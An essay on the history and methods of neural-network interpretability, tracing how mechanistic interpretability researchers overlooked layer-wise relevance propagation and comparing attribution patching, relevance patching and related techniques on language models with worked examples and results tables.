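Even after the new word came into use, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were still used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

The name "mechanistic" gave later arrivals a simple contrast with other interpretability work. When someone on a safety forum asked why the field was called mechanistic, another user replied that many forms of interpretability make no reference to how the network functions, and gave saliency maps as a classic example. This is wrong about LRP, which uses the weights and activations of every layer it passes through. A newcomer who believed the reply would have had no reason to look at LRP and would never have learned the original objection to it. A deliberate decision by a few people around 2018 could therefore have left those who joined later simply unfamiliar with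 LRP.

### Taste and reading habits

Nanda intended his 2022 *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to be a canonical guide for people entering the field. He saw no clear consensus on the goals of interpretability in general or on what counts as good evidence, and he recommended two well-known papers on that problem from outside the safety community. For anything missing from the glossary, he suggested a web search or the Alignment Forum. Neither would have helped readers find LRP unless they already had some idea of what to look for.

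The guide also compares mechanistic work with the broader field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda avoided a strict technical definition in the guide and wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" because of its culture, "research taste" and standards for forming beliefs. Many scientific fields have boundaries like this, and newcomers can learn a good deal from a group's taste, but an outsider can do little to cross such a boundary. A Berlin researcher could have shown that an LRP rule was accurate, and the work might still not have felt like mechanistic interpretability.

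The boundary also led to some odd classifications. Nanda, one of the field's best-known teachers, counted activation patching, the field's standard test, as mechanistic. But he excluded the 2022 paper he credited with the technique, which used patching to edit facts stored in a language model. He was also wrong about the origin, since two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, and one of them published at BlackboxNLP, the computational linguists' workshop. Small mistakes like this are easy to make when a method spreads by word of mouth.

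Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, described the habits behind such mistakes in the same series as his 2023 post comparing saliency methods with an edge detector. He wrote that he had often heard people in the safety community advise junior researchers to start on projects rather than focus much on reading the literature. He had also heard them refer to everything outside mechanistic work, somewhat pejoratively, as "traditional interpretability". Most of the community worked in a few places and kept in touch through friendships and the Alignment Forum.

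Casper gave no names or numbers, so it is hard to know how common this advice was. He thanked Olah and Nanda for discussions and comments, which suggests that they had a chance to object, but not that they agreed. The advice is reasonable for a beginner who would otherwise read for a year and build nothing. But when a whole community follows it, few people will notice that someone else has already built the tool.

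Casper's most detailed example concerned vocabulary. *Zoom In* called a neuron "polysemantic" if it responded to several unrelated things. Other researchers had discussed closely related problems since 2012 under the name "entanglement". Casper believed that Olah and his colleagues knew of this work but had engaged with it too little, and that the new terms cut younger researchers off from the older papers. Something similar may have happened with LRP, since the names "relevance propagation" and "attribution patching" don't show how alike the two methods are.

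Casper thought the safety community had neglected research on program synthesis, disentanglement and several other subjects, but he was not arguing for LRP in particular. He also wrote that some approaches to interpretability really were unproductive, and referred readers to his earlier posts, including the one on saliency. A student who followed his advice to read more widely might still have skipped the LRP papers from Berlin.

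Casper's views count against the idea that different aims kept people away from LRP. In a 2023 podcast interview with Filan, he said that interpretability should help people find and fix bugs in models, especially those that a test set doesn't reveal. He thought that most safety researchers in the field focused too much on basic understanding. His own aims were close to those of Lapuschkin and colleagues, who had used LRP to find such bugs in image classifiers. He still had a low opinion of saliency methods because of their poor results.

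### The argument under Casper's post

Several readers agreed with Casper. One had noticed the same insularity in research on how AI systems might learn human values. Another, who had recently moved into interpretability, had just spent a week skimming the explainable AI literature and found the post well timed. Even a reader who defended a colleague's theory against the charge that it reinvented earlier work conceded that people in AI safety were "quite insular" and often unaware of the literature.

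A missing citation does not always mean that researchers were unaware of earlier work. Causal scrubbing is a method from the safety community for testing hypotheses about a network's mechanism. A reader suggested that it was closely related to several papers by Geiger, Icard and Potts (Potts later wrote the piece on sceptics) about when a simple model of a task faithfully represents a complicated network. One of the method's developers replied that they had known these papers well and considered their own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite them.

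Critics can also underestimate how much the other side has read. In 2023 someone on Twitter criticised Anthropic for not grounding its interpretability research in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements. But in his talk, Olah said that compressed sensing is deeply connected to superposition, his name for the way networks seem to store more features than they have neurons.

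The most hostile reply came from a reader who strongly downvoted the post because they thought reinvention was valuable. The reader argued that people don't see every consequence of what they know and fail to learn from much of the evidence they have, so looking at an old idea in a new way can be a shortcut to something they would otherwise have missed. The reader also argued that working out an idea for oneself teaches a general way of solving problems, which using a finished result does not. Casper accepted that reframing could be productive but saw no reason to think it usually was. He thought it had mostly caused confusion in the cases he had described.

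Another, more measured commenter wrote that groups often study the same thing under different names. Academics joke, the commenter noted, that someone will always complain about a missing citation to their favourite work. The commenter added that nobody can engage with everything in a large and messy literature, and that two papers on one topic rarely do exactly the same technical work. The commenter wanted Casper to show that someone had claimed a result as new when it was already in another paper, or that the separate vocabularies had caused real confusion.

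LRP is a better test of this argument than most of Casper's examples, because one version of Nanda's formula nearly matches LRP's basic rule. That is close to the kind of evidence the commenter asked for. But Nanda did not claim to have invented gradient-based attribution, and he used it for something new, predicting the result of activation patching. Defenders of reinvention can fairly point out that someone who had started from heatmaps might not have thought of that use. They give no reason, though, to keep ignoring the older method once the new one works.

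### A second community that the newcomers overlooked

The computational linguists who studied language models before 2021 make a useful comparison, because mechanistic researchers overlooked them too. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how much the two groups had in common:

| Earlier research on language | Later mechanistic research |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with word vectors, from 2013 | Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations |
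| Probes, small classifiers that test what information a hidden layer contains, from 2016 | Linear probes for features |
| Neurons linked to sentiment or syntax, from 2017 | Neurons and other components as parts of circuits |
| Sparse, more readable word representations, from 2018 | Sparse autoencoders |

Some of the linguists were openly annoyed. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found BlackboxNLP, complained that a new paper on the inner representations of language models ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov also invited mechanistic researchers to submit to the linguists' conferences, and some of them joined a panel discussion at BlackboxNLP that year.

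German public money cannot explain this second gap, because the linguists worked in several countries. Belinkov was at the Technion in Israel, and Saphra and Wiegreffe were at American institutions. Safety money is harder to rule out, because it went mainly to people on the mechanistic side, but by 2024 it seems to have been drawing the two groups together. Saphra and Wiegreffe list millions of dollars in grants, keen students and free pizza among the reasons linguists had begun to call their work mechanistic.

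An interest in heatmaps cannot explain the split either. The linguists wanted to know which parts of a model do what, and Saphra and Wiegreffe regard mechanistic work on language as a direct continuation of the linguists' work. Many mechanistic researchers were also motivated by the fear that language models might threaten humanity's survival. That fear influenced who joined the field, but it didn't change what they asked about a hidden layer.

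The effect on the faithfulness explanation is more complicated. The linguists' methods had also had some embarrassing failures. Many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, which is about as bad as a heatmap that barely changes when the network is scrambled. The linguists responded with better baselines and stricter probes. If these failures had kept mechanistic researchers away, one would expect them to have cited the failures. Belinkov complained that the new paper had overlooked the improved baselines along with everything else, which is better explained by ignorance of the linguists' work than by distrust of it.

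Mechanistic researchers eventually used probes despite the bad results. In an interview with Wiblin, Nanda, who by then ran Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. He also co-wrote the 2025 paper that combined LRP with patching. In both cases he adopted an older method from outside his community after it had proved useful for his own work, so the taste he described in 2022 could evidently change.

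Separate venues, separate recruitment and unfamiliarity are all plausible explanations for the second gap. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, and some came from outside machine learning. Since 2021, MATS, the training programme that later supported Rezaei Jafari, had become an important way into the field for such people. The two sides also misread each other. Mechanistic researchers may have thought the linguists were uninterested because they never appeared on the forums, but many linguists did not know there was anything there to read. The same could easily have happened in Berlin after the end of 2021.

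If researchers could overlook others who studied the same models with similar tools, they could even more easily overlook a German group known for heatmaps of photographs. Hostility to saliency maps may have started the separation from LRP, but their failure to notice more similar work suggests that the separation could have continued without that hostility.

### Where the comparison breaks down

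Mechanistic researchers turned away from saliency methods while they were still studying image classifiers and publishing in Distill. They began to overlook the linguists at least a year later, when they moved to language models in 2021. Olah's posts describe a deliberate decision about saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have good reason to look for a similar decision about the linguists, report none and call that split a historical accident.

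Mechanistic researchers also had less to rediscover in computer vision. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the circuits approach "crucial and novel" in that field, whereas in language processing it continued existing work. A linguist could complain in 2023 that the newcomers were repeating old experiments, but an LRP researcher had less reason to do so in 2020, because nobody in Berlin had analyzed a network neuron by neuron and rebuilt part of it by hand.

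The two cases partly overlap. LRP researchers had presented their work at a computational linguistics workshop in 2016, so part of the LRP literature belonged to the field that mechanistic researchers later overlooked. Someone who had read that field's work carefully might well have come across LRP.

The linguists' story is much better documented, but mostly by the linguists themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe had published in that community before the circuits programme reached language models. They discussed their account with Olah and Nanda, which should have caught the worst errors, but many of the complaints they quote, with permission, are tweets. People tweet when something irritates them, so linguists who had no complaint about the newcomers, or hadn't noticed them, left less of a record.

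### Voices from explainable AI

In a short history of the field, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box. He adds that he can't do justice to the full story, and that his view is coloured by what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same caution applies to most of these accounts, because they come from people on the American side of the split or close to it.

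People who know explainable AI better tell the story differently. One commenter on a safety forum objected that the usual history of the field left out work on explainable AI, except for work by people in the forum's own circle. The commenter also questioned why Olah had coined a term to escape the weaknesses of other explanation methods when mechanistic methods kept running into the same ones. A writer on interpretable machine learning was merely puzzled, and would class many mechanistic methods as "model-specific interpretability", meaning that they depend on a model's internals and not just its inputs and outputs. LRP would belong in the same category, so on this view the two programmes were always closely related.

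These people's comments can help explain why safety-motivated researchers passed over LRP, but none of them developed it, so their comments are poor evidence about why the Berlin group made so little use of circuits. A Berlin researcher who had read *Zoom In* could have run LRP on its curve detectors in an afternoon. Some of the Berlin group were already reading safety research in 2019, so their recollections of the following two years would be especially valuable.

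## What safety-motivated research lost: experiments that add LRP to its tools

Mechanistic researchers could also have run LRP on their own models, and in 2025 Nanda helped a Berlin team do so. Their experiment is a good measure of what the community had been missing because it added LRP to attribution patching, a tool the community already used. Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching, so anyone can check how close the estimate comes to the real result with and without LRP.

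### What a gradient misses

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a swap as (a′ − a) · g, the change in a component's activation times the gradient. It is attractive because it is fast. Nanda gave the example of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 1,200 attention heads, and a prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Patching each head at each position would take 120,000 runs. The estimate needs two forward runs and one backward run, which together take about as much compute as four forward runs, so it is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda wanted researchers to use it to generate hypotheses and then test them with more rigorous methods.

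A gradient is the slope at one point, so it correctly predicts the effect of a large change only if the output changes linearly, and several operations in a transformer are nonlinear. Nanda found gradient-based estimates decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

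Syed and colleagues measured the problem in 2023. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they compared attribution patching's estimates of the effects of connections between components with the true effects. The estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27, a correlation of about 0.52). From the slope of the best-fitting line, 0.531, they concluded that attribution patching overestimated effects by a factor of about two. They also moved one badly overestimated connection in small steps from its original value to its partner's value. The effect grew at first and then levelled off, which could not be predicted from the slope at the starting point.

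On two of three tasks, the method still did better than the leading automatic method, which used real patching, at recovering circuits that researchers had already mapped. A crude estimate can be enough for this, because recovering a circuit only requires ranking the important connections above the unimportant ones.

### The repairs of 2024

Kramár and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, looked for important components that attribution patching had ranked too low. They worried less about false positives, because researchers can patch the highest-ranked components directly and discard those that have no effect. Researchers can find the missed components only by patching everything, and in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

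One cause of the misses was the softmax problem that Elhage and colleagues had pointed out in 2021. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's score is higher by 6. The first word then gets 99.75 per cent of the attention. A swap that makes the scores equal cuts this to 50 per cent, but an estimate from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of only about 1.5 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues therefore recomputed the softmax with the swapped queries or keys, the vectors that determine the scores, and used the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

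Other misses occurred when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. A component might raise the output by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −10, the estimate is zero and the component drops out of the ranking. The team repeated the backward pass many times, switching off the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaged the absolute values of the estimates. When the gradient through the later layer is off, the estimate is 10, the direct effect alone.

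The team called the repaired method AtP* and tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other approaches they tried, and the repairs generally improved it further. The team also showed how to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect the method missed, by patching random groups of the remaining components.

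Kramár and colleagues credited the linear approximation to papers from 2016 and 2017 as well as to Nanda, so they had looked into its history. Their fixes keep the gradient and work around it where it fails. Two years earlier, researchers in Berlin and Tel Aviv had published a different fix, which changes the backward pass at the layers that distort it.

### Freezing the denominator

That remedy starts from conservation. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, asked how much relevance survives LayerNorm, the step in which a transformer subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. If relevance is activation times gradient, the surviving fraction is

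1 − Var / (ε + Var),

where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 gets through.

Ali and colleagues proposed treating the denominator and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This takes very little programming. The programmer marks both so that the software ignores how they depend on the input, then computes activation times gradient as usual.

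A simplified normalisation step with two inputs shows the benefits and costs of a constant denominator:

y = x1 / √(x1² + x2²).

At (3, 4) the denominator is 5 and y is 0.6. The gradient is 0.128 for x1 and −0.096 for x2. With the denominator frozen at 5, the slopes become 0.2 and 0. The two methods then predict the following changes in y:

| Change to the input | True effect on y | Gradient estimate | Estimate with frozen denominator |
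|---|---|---|---|
| Set x1 to 0 | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| Set x2 to 0 | +0.4 | +0.384 | 0 |
| Raise x1 from 3 to 4 | +0.107 | +0.128 | +0.2 |
| Replace (3, 4) with (5, 0) | +0.4 | +0.64 | +0.4 |

Freezing the denominator corrects the estimate for removing x1 but makes the estimate for removing x2 much worse, because x2 affects y only through the denominator. For the modest change in the third row, the ordinary gradient is closer than the frozen one. The table also illustrates the theorem about lost relevance. Activation times gradient gives x1 a relevance of 0.384 and x2 −0.384, which add up to zero instead of 0.6. The frozen version gives 0.6 and 0, so it conserves the total but misses the influence of x2.

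The last row may be the most relevant to patching, because swapping two names in a sentence could easily change the direction of the residual stream much more than its length. In that row, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, so the denominator stays constant and the LRP estimate is exact.

Activation functions cause a similar problem. Many language models use GELU, which turns x into x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At x = −1, the output is −0.159 and the slope is −0.083. Setting x to 0 raises the output by 0.159, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.083. An LRP rule that holds Φ(x) constant predicts this change correctly, but it is only approximate when x is set to a value other than zero.

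According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of the rules by Ali and colleagues left out this step in the MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately between the attention layers. Anyone who used that code in 2022 would have had the repair for normalisation but not the one for activation functions.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap by passing relevance through activation functions unchanged. It disagreed with the 2022 paper about freezing the attention weights, which stops relevance at the softmax and so leaves out of the scores what determined those weights. The new method gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values, the vectors that carry the information the head moves. It then passes the first half back through a linear approximation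 of the softmax. A softmax over N zeros gives each one 1/N, so a constant term absorbs some of the relevance, as the bias does in ordinary LRP. The method scores every hidden neuron with about as much compute as one backward pass, and the team released it as free software.

### Relevance patching on eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues put the LRP rules into attribution patching, in work that began with partial support from a safety training programme. Their relevance patching estimates the effect of a swap as

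(a′ − a) · ρ,

where ρ is the relevance that LRP assigns per unit of activation. In the toy network from the first section, h1 had an activation of 3 and a relevance of 6, so ρ is 2, the same as the gradient. The two estimates differ only in networks with operations that the LRP rules treat specially.

The experiments used the frozen denominator, the rule for activation functions, and the basic rule for linear layers. For the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, which multiply some activations together, the researchers added a rule that halves the relevance to avoid counting it twice. They described the rule that freezes attention weights but did not use it, so their results do not test that half of the 2022 proposal.

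They used 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Ben and Anna, and compared the estimated effects with those from activation patching. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching, followed by the correlation for relevance patching, both rounded to two decimal places:

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
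| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

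The paper's abstract cites the increase from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the largest in the table. The median across the eight models is a fairer summary. Relevance patching raised it from 0.50 to 0.96 for MLP outputs and from 0.69 to 0.88 for the residual stream. For attention outputs, the median rose only from 0.94 to 0.96, because attribution patching already did well there in most models. Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons and slightly worse on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small.

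Relevance patching did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the table, where it never scored above 0.622. It reached 0.981 for MLP outputs in Qwen2-0.5B, a much smaller model from the same family. This suggests that relevance patching gets worse as models get larger, though two models are not enough to be sure. This matters for safety because safety researchers worry about models far larger than any of these.

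Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that estimated every effect at twice its true size would still score 1. The researchers compared relevance patching with the original form of attribution patching, not the version Kramár and colleagues repaired in 2024. The repairs for queries and keys would not have directly affected these components, but the repair for cancellation might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

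It isn't clear which LRP rule helped most. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not report how much each rule contributed, although switching the rules off one at a time would be easy. Nanda had partly blamed normalisation for the poor estimates in the residual stream, so its rule is the obvious candidate. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that, to the researchers' surprise, attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small with LayerNorm removed than in the original. Some of the error must come from other nonlinear operations, and GELU is a good candidate because its gradient can have the wrong sign.

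### A comparison with integrated gradients

Mechanistic researchers already had a more accurate substitute for attribution patching. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at many points between the original value and the partner's value, so it accounts for changes in the gradient along the way. In the two-input example, averaging the gradient as each input moves to its partner's value gives the correct effects, −0.6 for x1 (which goes from 3 to 0) and +0.4 for x2. Freezing the denominator gives the correct effect only for x1. However, integrated gradients takes more compute, since every extra point needs another forward and backward run.

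Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two methods on circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 examples to find circuits and another 100 to test them, with ten steps for integrated gradients. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

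(L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅)).

L(M) is the full model's preference for the right verb form, L(∅) is the preference when every component has its average value, and L(C) is the preference when only the circuit works normally. If these are 5, 1 and 4.2, the faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.8.

Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful when the circuits consisted of individual neurons. It needed two forward passes and one backward pass, so researchers who used integrated gradients had lost computing time but little or no accuracy. The saving would matter more in a large model, but this comparison used Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the study.

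Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledged that users must choose the rules to suit each model, which gradient methods do not require. They also noted that the gains were smaller for attention outputs and that the models were modest in size. Their tasks had ready-made partner sentences and a one-token answer. They left longer, freely written text for later work. In such text, it may be unclear what the partner sentence should be.

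### The same step in circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing, a 2025 method for mapping how features in a language model influence one another on a given prompt, also holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. This makes the attention and normalisation layers linear for that prompt, so a feature's influence through them is its activation times a constant. Ali and colleagues fixed the same two quantities in 2022 for a similar reason.

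Despite that resemblance, Anthropic could easily have arrived at circuit tracing without drawing on LRP. Mechanistic researchers, including some at Anthropic, had been "freezing LayerNorm" since at least 2023. They wanted to split a model's output into contributions from its components, and these add up only if the model divides them all by the same number. Elhage and colleagues had avoided the problem in 2021 by training small models without LayerNorm.

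If so, the separation did less harm here than one might infer from the dates, because mechanistic researchers independently found half of the 2022 remedy within about a year. They used it to calculate direct contributions, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to estimate the effects of patching quickly, a use in which the errors were larger and easier to measure.

### Tests and extensions by other groups

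*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of removing one input at a time, and gives reasons for caution about LRP's rules. The researchers worked in the United States and Japan, and none of them had helped develop LRP.

They first showed that LRP can give two different explanations of the same function. If relevance is split equally at each multiplication, a network that computes 24 as (2 × 3) × 4 gives 2, 3 and 4 relevances of 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes it as 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero changes the result by 24 in both networks. When You and colleagues trained a small attention network on handwritten digits and ran it with its multiplications grouped in these two ways, the two sets of LRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

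They then tested BERT on short film reviews. Scores from the rule that freezes attention weights correlated at 0.52 with the effect of removing words, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the two LRP methods were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. By another measure, based on removing words in order of importance, AttnLRP was slightly better on the short reviews and slightly worse on the long ones.

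These correlations are much lower than most of those for relevance patching, but the two studies measured different things. You and colleagues scored input words, whose relevance has to pass back through all of BERT's layers, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored components inside the network and compared the scores with the effect of a swap instead of a deletion. The BERT study therefore neither contradicts nor replicates the relevance-patching results. It suggests that relevance patching might improve if it also froze attention, a rule that helped most in the middle and late layers and that the relevance-patching experiments had left out.

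Other work has tried to remove the need to choose rules for each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version of LRP that follows the graph of elementary operations that standard software records when it runs a network. It needs a rule for each type of operation instead of each type of layer, so the same code should work on many architectures. If it works well in practice, it would remove one of the better reasons to prefer gradients.

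*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a paper on scoring model components funded by the Korean government, cites both relevance patching and AttnLRP. This shows some interest outside Berlin and the safety community, but a citation doesn't test the method, as a second team could by repeating the comparison with activation patching on other tasks.

### One year late or three

The length of the delay depends on when the LRP rules became good enough for transformers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), published ten months before *Zoom In*, used LRP to score a transformer's attention heads. It stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest to measure the relevance of heads rather than input words. Using LRP to rank internal components therefore predates the circuits programme. But Achtibat and colleagues later wrote that earlier attempts to adapt LRP to transformers had produced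 unstable or unfaithful scores, so a mechanistic interpretability researcher who tried one in 2020 might have given up.

Ali and colleagues released their rules in February 2022, the same year as Nanda's work on attribution patching. The rules remedy one of attribution patching's weaknesses, but no one combined the two until 2025, about three years later.

A shorter estimate is also defensible. The early code lacked the rule for activation functions, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credit the version of that rule they used to a 2024 paper. AttnLRP and its ready-made software also date from 2024, so someone who wanted to download a complete set of rules would have been only about a year late. But a researcher who knew LRP well could have filled the gap in 2022, because LRP had always passed relevance through a ReLU unchanged and GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. Three years is therefore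 a fair estimate for a community that included someone who knew LRP, but the mechanistic community apparently had no such person.

### Would it have changed a safety result?

If Nanda had used the 2022 rules from the start, he would probably have got better estimates for MLP outputs and the residual stream in small models. But these are also the components that researchers can most easily patch directly instead of estimating. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so patching every MLP output for a 15-token sentence takes only 540 runs. Kramár and colleagues wrote that, for this reason, their own method offered no benefit for large components and short prompts. Fast estimates matter most for neurons, features and long prompts, and the evidence for relevance patching in those cases is one experiment on a model with 70 million parameters.

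A more accurate estimate doesn't always lead to a better circuit, either. Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits well using estimates with an R² of only 0.27. Researchers who checked their leading candidates with real patching would also have caught many of the errors, though not the components that the estimate had missed.

Even a perfect ranking would only show researchers where to look. The relevance patching experiments were about names and verb endings, and none tested whether a model was deceiving anyone or pursuing an unintended goal. The comparison also leaves out other possible uses of LRP, such as the kind of audit that found the source tag in the horse pictures.

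The delay may still have wasted some people's time. In GPT-2 Small, which is often used for practice, the correlation for MLP outputs was 0.195 without the LRP rules and 0.992 with them. Nanda had warned that the estimate could mislead, particularly in the first MLP layer, but a beginner who trusted it could have spent weeks on the wrong components. Repeating a safety-relevant study that relied on attribution patching, but with relevance patching instead, would show whether its conclusions change.

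## What relevance-propagation research lost: interventions, features and circuits

The Berlin group also went without tools that would have helped it. By 2020 other researchers were swapping activations inside networks to see which components mattered. Olah and colleagues had described neurons that respond to several unrelated things and were trying to work out which algorithms groups of neurons implement. Berlin researchers took up much of this work, often years later, though they had sometimes already built a partial substitute.

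### Removing pixels and replacing activations

For years, LRP researchers mostly checked their explanations by changing the input. They overwrote the highest-scoring squares of an image, or pasted a source tag onto a picture of a sports car. These experiments can show that part of an image affects the prediction, but not which part of the network carries the effect.

In the toy network, the input (1, 2) gives an output of 7, with h1 = 3 and h2 = 1. Changing an input or a hidden unit has these effects:

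| Intervention | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Set the input x2 to 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Keep the input, but give h1 its value at (1, 0) | 3 | −4 |
| Keep the input, but give h2 its value at (1, 0) | 8 | +1 |
| Keep the input, but set h1 to 0 | 1 | −6 |

Removing x2 lowers the output by 3, which happens to match its relevance. The two swaps show that this change consists of −4 through h1 and +1 through h2. A network with quite different hidden units could give the same output for every input, and no experiment on the inputs would tell the two networks apart. This was a particular drawback for LRP because it also scores hidden units, and removing pixels cannot directly check those scores.

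Setting h1 to zero is also an internal intervention, but it removes everything h1 contributes, while the swap removes only what h1 contributes to the difference between two inputs. Berlin researchers were already deleting units by 2021. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper from that year in which several of LRP's developers used relevance to prune image networks. Pruning means removing the parts a network can do without, usually to make it smaller.

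The group intervened inside networks well before it worked on circuits, but for a different purpose. The clearest case of Berlin researchers swapping activations is the 2025 work on relevance patching, which came about five years after other groups first did this in neural networks.

### A backward pass through chosen units

Meanwhile, the group had developed its own way to study the hidden layers. An ordinary heatmap might highlight a bird's head without showing whether the network used the colour of the eye or its shape. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP) to address this.

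CRP is LRP with a filter. The user chooses some hidden units, and the backward pass discards the relevance of all the others in that layer:

R_i←j = (x_i · w_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j

Here m_j is 1 for a chosen unit and 0 for the rest. In the toy network, keeping only h1 gives the inputs relevances of 2 and 4, and keeping only h2 gives them 2 and −1. These add up to the ordinary LRP result of 4 and 3. CRP separates two explanations that a normal heatmap adds together, and it needs only one backward pass for each choice of units.

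In image networks, the researchers usually chose whole channels, each of which applies one filter across the picture. To see what a channel represents, they collected the pictures in which it had the most relevance and cropped them to the relevant part. Most earlier work had picked the pictures that activated the channel most, but a channel can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the prediction.

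For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the most relevant channels responded to dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes. The dots mattered most, although heatmaps of birds nearly always highlighted the head or upper body.

CRP exposed another copyright problem. A heatmap for a picture of a safe highlighted a watermark across the middle. The researchers set the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and recorded how the network's confidence changed. The filters helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them. The researchers also searched for other classes that used these filters. They found that one of them, filter 361, was highly relevant for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, because many photographs of those objects had similar watermarks.

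Activation patching would have made this a more precise test. The researchers could have painted over the watermark, recorded the 20 filters' values on the clean picture, and substituted them when the network processed the watermarked one. That would have removed the watermark's influence through those filters and left their other functions intact. Achtibat and colleagues warned against simply deleting filter 361 because the network also used it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

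They cite the Circuits thread among works suggesting that hidden units represent concepts people can understand. This is a passing mention by the definition used earlier for *Zoom In*'s references, but it shows that the Berlin group knew of the circuits programme by 2023.

### Neurons with several meanings

Filter 361 is an example of what *Zoom In* called polysemanticity. CRP's masks work best if each channel represents one concept. Achtibat and colleagues assumed this for simplicity but acknowledged that a concept may be spread over several filters. Their way of choosing pictures helps a little, because relevance depends on the class the network is predicting. A user can ask what filter 361 does for pumas and get whiskers instead of watermarks. They also cited a 2022 paper, co-written by two of LRP's inventors, on splitting explanations among subspaces of a layer, which need not line up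 with single neurons.

The mechanistic community's best-known answer is the sparse autoencoder, which usually has many more features than the original layer has neurons. It is trained to reconstruct the layer's activations accurately while using few features at a time.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and cats produce the activations (1, 0), cars (0, 1) and snow (1, 1). The first neuron fires for both cats and snow, so its activation alone doesn't distinguish them. A sparse autoencoder could learn a separate feature for each of the three. But if a picture with both a cat and a car also produces (1, 1), the autoencoder will probably activate only the snow feature, because that takes one feature instead of two. Sparse autoencoders only partly solve this problem, because the features they find depend on the sparsity penalty as well as on the network.

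*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), by researchers in Berlin and Potsdam, instead treats a neuron as having several meanings and describes each one. PRISM runs a large collection of texts through a language model and keeps 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a neuron's activations. It sorts them by meaning into five groups, and a second language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, describes what each group has in common. An earlier OpenAI project had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of that neuron include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

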